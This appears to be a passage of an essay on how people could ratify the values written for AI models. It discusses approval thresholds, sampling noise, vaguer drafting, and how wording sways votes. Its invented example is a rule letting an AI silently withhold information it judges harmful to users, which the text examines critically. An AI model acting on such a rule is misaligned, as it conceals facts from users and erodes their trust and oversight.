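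Measuring support in small groups takes a large sample. In a vote of 300 people, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has about 30 members. If its true support is 66%, chance alone can move the result by 17 points in either direction. Many acceptable proposals would fail because one small group happened to score low, and some unacceptable ones would pass.

A drafter that controls the content can also meet a high threshold by making the proposal more general. The 2024 objectives easily beat both thresholds, and they were more general than the policy that had won 76%. A threshold is therefore a stronger safeguard when it applies to definite rules or budgets than to broad aims. The formal result doesn't cover a proposer who responds to a stricter approval rule by making the proposal vaguer.

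A high approval threshold normally protects the status quo. If a no vote leaves the developer's own values in force, a high threshold keeps the developer in charge more often. Ratifiers should decide before the vote which values will apply if the draft is rejected. They might choose the last text that people approved, or a narrow set of rules that expires after a fixed time.

Nevada requires voters to approve a citizens' amendment to the state constitution at two successive general elections. An AI developer could likewise hold a second vote a few months after the first, once ratifiers had watched a trial model use the new values. Approval that lasted until the second vote would be less likely to result from clever phrasing. This too is an inference, but it has some support from the persuasion experiments, in which most of an AI's effect on opinions had disappeared after five to ten months.

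In 2023, Konya and colleagues asked people whether they supported a policy, had them evaluate each clause, and then asked again in the same session. Support rose every time. Reading the clauses may have reassured people, or they may have felt bound to approve the whole after agreeing with most of the parts. A delay before the second question would help separate these explanations, because people would be less likely to remember what they had said about each clause.

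A year's delay could outlast the models that the text was for, since OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. The developer could also spend that time campaigning. A shorter wait, with the new values in force only in the trial model, would reduce both problems but leave less time for the first impression to fade.

### One value in three wordings

Suppose an AI drafter proposes a rule that lets a model withhold information without telling the user, if it judges that the information would seriously harm them. The developer tests three descriptions of the rule, each on a separate random group of 1,000 people. The wordings and figures are invented.

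| Description | Approval (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| "The AI should put people's wellbeing first." | 71% |
| "The AI may withhold information that it judges would seriously harm the user." | 58% |
| "The AI may decide what you are not allowed to know." | 44% |

With groups this large, chance produces gaps of about four points, so the wording clearly matters. At most 44% of people would approve the rule under all three descriptions, and at most 29% would reject it under all three. That leaves at least 27% whose answer depends on the description they receive, which is enough to decide the vote.

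Ratifiers who learn only that 71% approved would think the rule was popular. Raising the threshold to two-thirds would not protect them, because the first description, which reveals the least about the rule, would still pass. Requiring a majority under every description would be too strict, because an opponent could block any proposal by adding a sufficiently hostile sentence.

The average of the three figures, about 58%, is no better, because it depends on which descriptions the developer happened to test. A fourth that also won 71% would raise it to 61%. The middle description is the most informative of the three, but it isn't neutral, because like the other two it leaves out that the model may withhold information without telling the user. Informed support could therefore be lower than 44%, or higher than 71% if people turned out to have good reasons for wanting the rule.

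Ratifiers should conclude that they don't yet know whether people want this rule, and should refuse to treat any of the three scores as approval. The next step is to show all three groups the same cases, including one in which the model silently leaves out a fact about a medicine, check that people have understood them, and ask again. The result could come out in several ways:

- If all three groups end up near 60%, most people accept the rule when they know what it does. The first description had won about 11 points of approval that people later withdrew.
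- If all three end up near 40%, the approval for the first two descriptions depended on people not knowing about the silence.
- If the groups stay far apart, the first description they read is still affecting their judgment, and no single figure can stand for what the public wants.

In the second case, and probably the third, the ratifiers should ask for two proposals, one on whether the model may withhold harmful information and one on whether it must tell the user when it does. Many people might approve withholding but insist on being told, and a single yes-or-no vote on the original rule could not show that.
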